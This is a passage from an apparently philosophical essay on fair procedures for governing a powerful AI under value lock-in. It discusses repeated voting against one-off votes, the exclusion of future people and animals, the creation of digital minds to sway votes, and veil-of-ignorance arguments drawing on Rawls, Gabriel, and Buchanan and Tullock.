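Such an institution could keep the promises that Shepsle's self-governing groups cannot, but its permanence makes winner-takes-all procedures much more dangerous. In the two-group example, majority rule was worth only 0.50 because a single vote settled everything. If the groups instead voted in each of ten periods, with equal chances of winning each time, a person who valued her side's average influence at its square root would value majority rule at about 0.70, almost the same as the proportional split. Repeated votes would therefore give a cautious person most of the protection she wants, but she loses that protection if the result of one vote is permanent.

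Lock-in could also prevent the reflection that made people willing to agree. Forethought points out that an institution determined to keep its values fixed might halt progress in philosophy. A conservationist who had accepted a procedure because she might change her mind would then have little chance to change it.

People could try to lock in only a procedure, such as a requirement that future decisions be democratic, but even this is not neutral between the two groups. If the AI leaves the land alone while people reflect, conservationists get what they want in the meantime, and the animals go on suffering. Reformers who foresee this will want a deadline, which conservationists will want to postpone.

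### Who cannot take part

Future people may have the most at stake in a permanent choice, and they can't vote on it. Like Rawls's choosers, voters know that they all live at the same time, so they have no selfish reason to protect later generations. Gabriel notes that an AI aligned with present people's preferences would protect future people only as far as present people care about them, and that present people probably care less about those in the distant future.

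An imagined veil can include future people, but somebody must first decide who belongs behind it. That decision can determine the result before anyone chooses. A chooser who might be a field mouse has good reason to side with the reformers, while one who is certain to be human may not. Gabriel asks whether animals and other sentient beings count, but we can't use the veil to answer that question.

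Digital minds, meaning AI systems that have experiences, would pose a further problem because people might be able to create them in any number. If there were 60 conservationists and 40 reformers, the reformers could win a majority vote by creating 21 digital supporters. Under a proportional split, creating 40 digital supporters would raise the reformers' share of influence from 40% to 57%. Fixing each group's share in advance would prevent this, but it would leave the new minds without any say of their own, even if they could suffer.

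Using a veil of ignorance already involves a moral commitment. Gabriel starts from the belief that people are free and equal, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* says Rawls intended his theory as the moral basis for a democratic society. Someone who thinks that divine law should govern an AI has no obvious reason to accept a procedure that hides her religion from her and treats every faith alike. Gabriel would answer that the alternative is for some people to impose their values on others. That should worry her only if she thinks others might impose their values on her.

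Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty requires less of her. She can keep her faith and accept a share of influence because she doubts that her side will prevail, just as each of the two churches could accept toleration.
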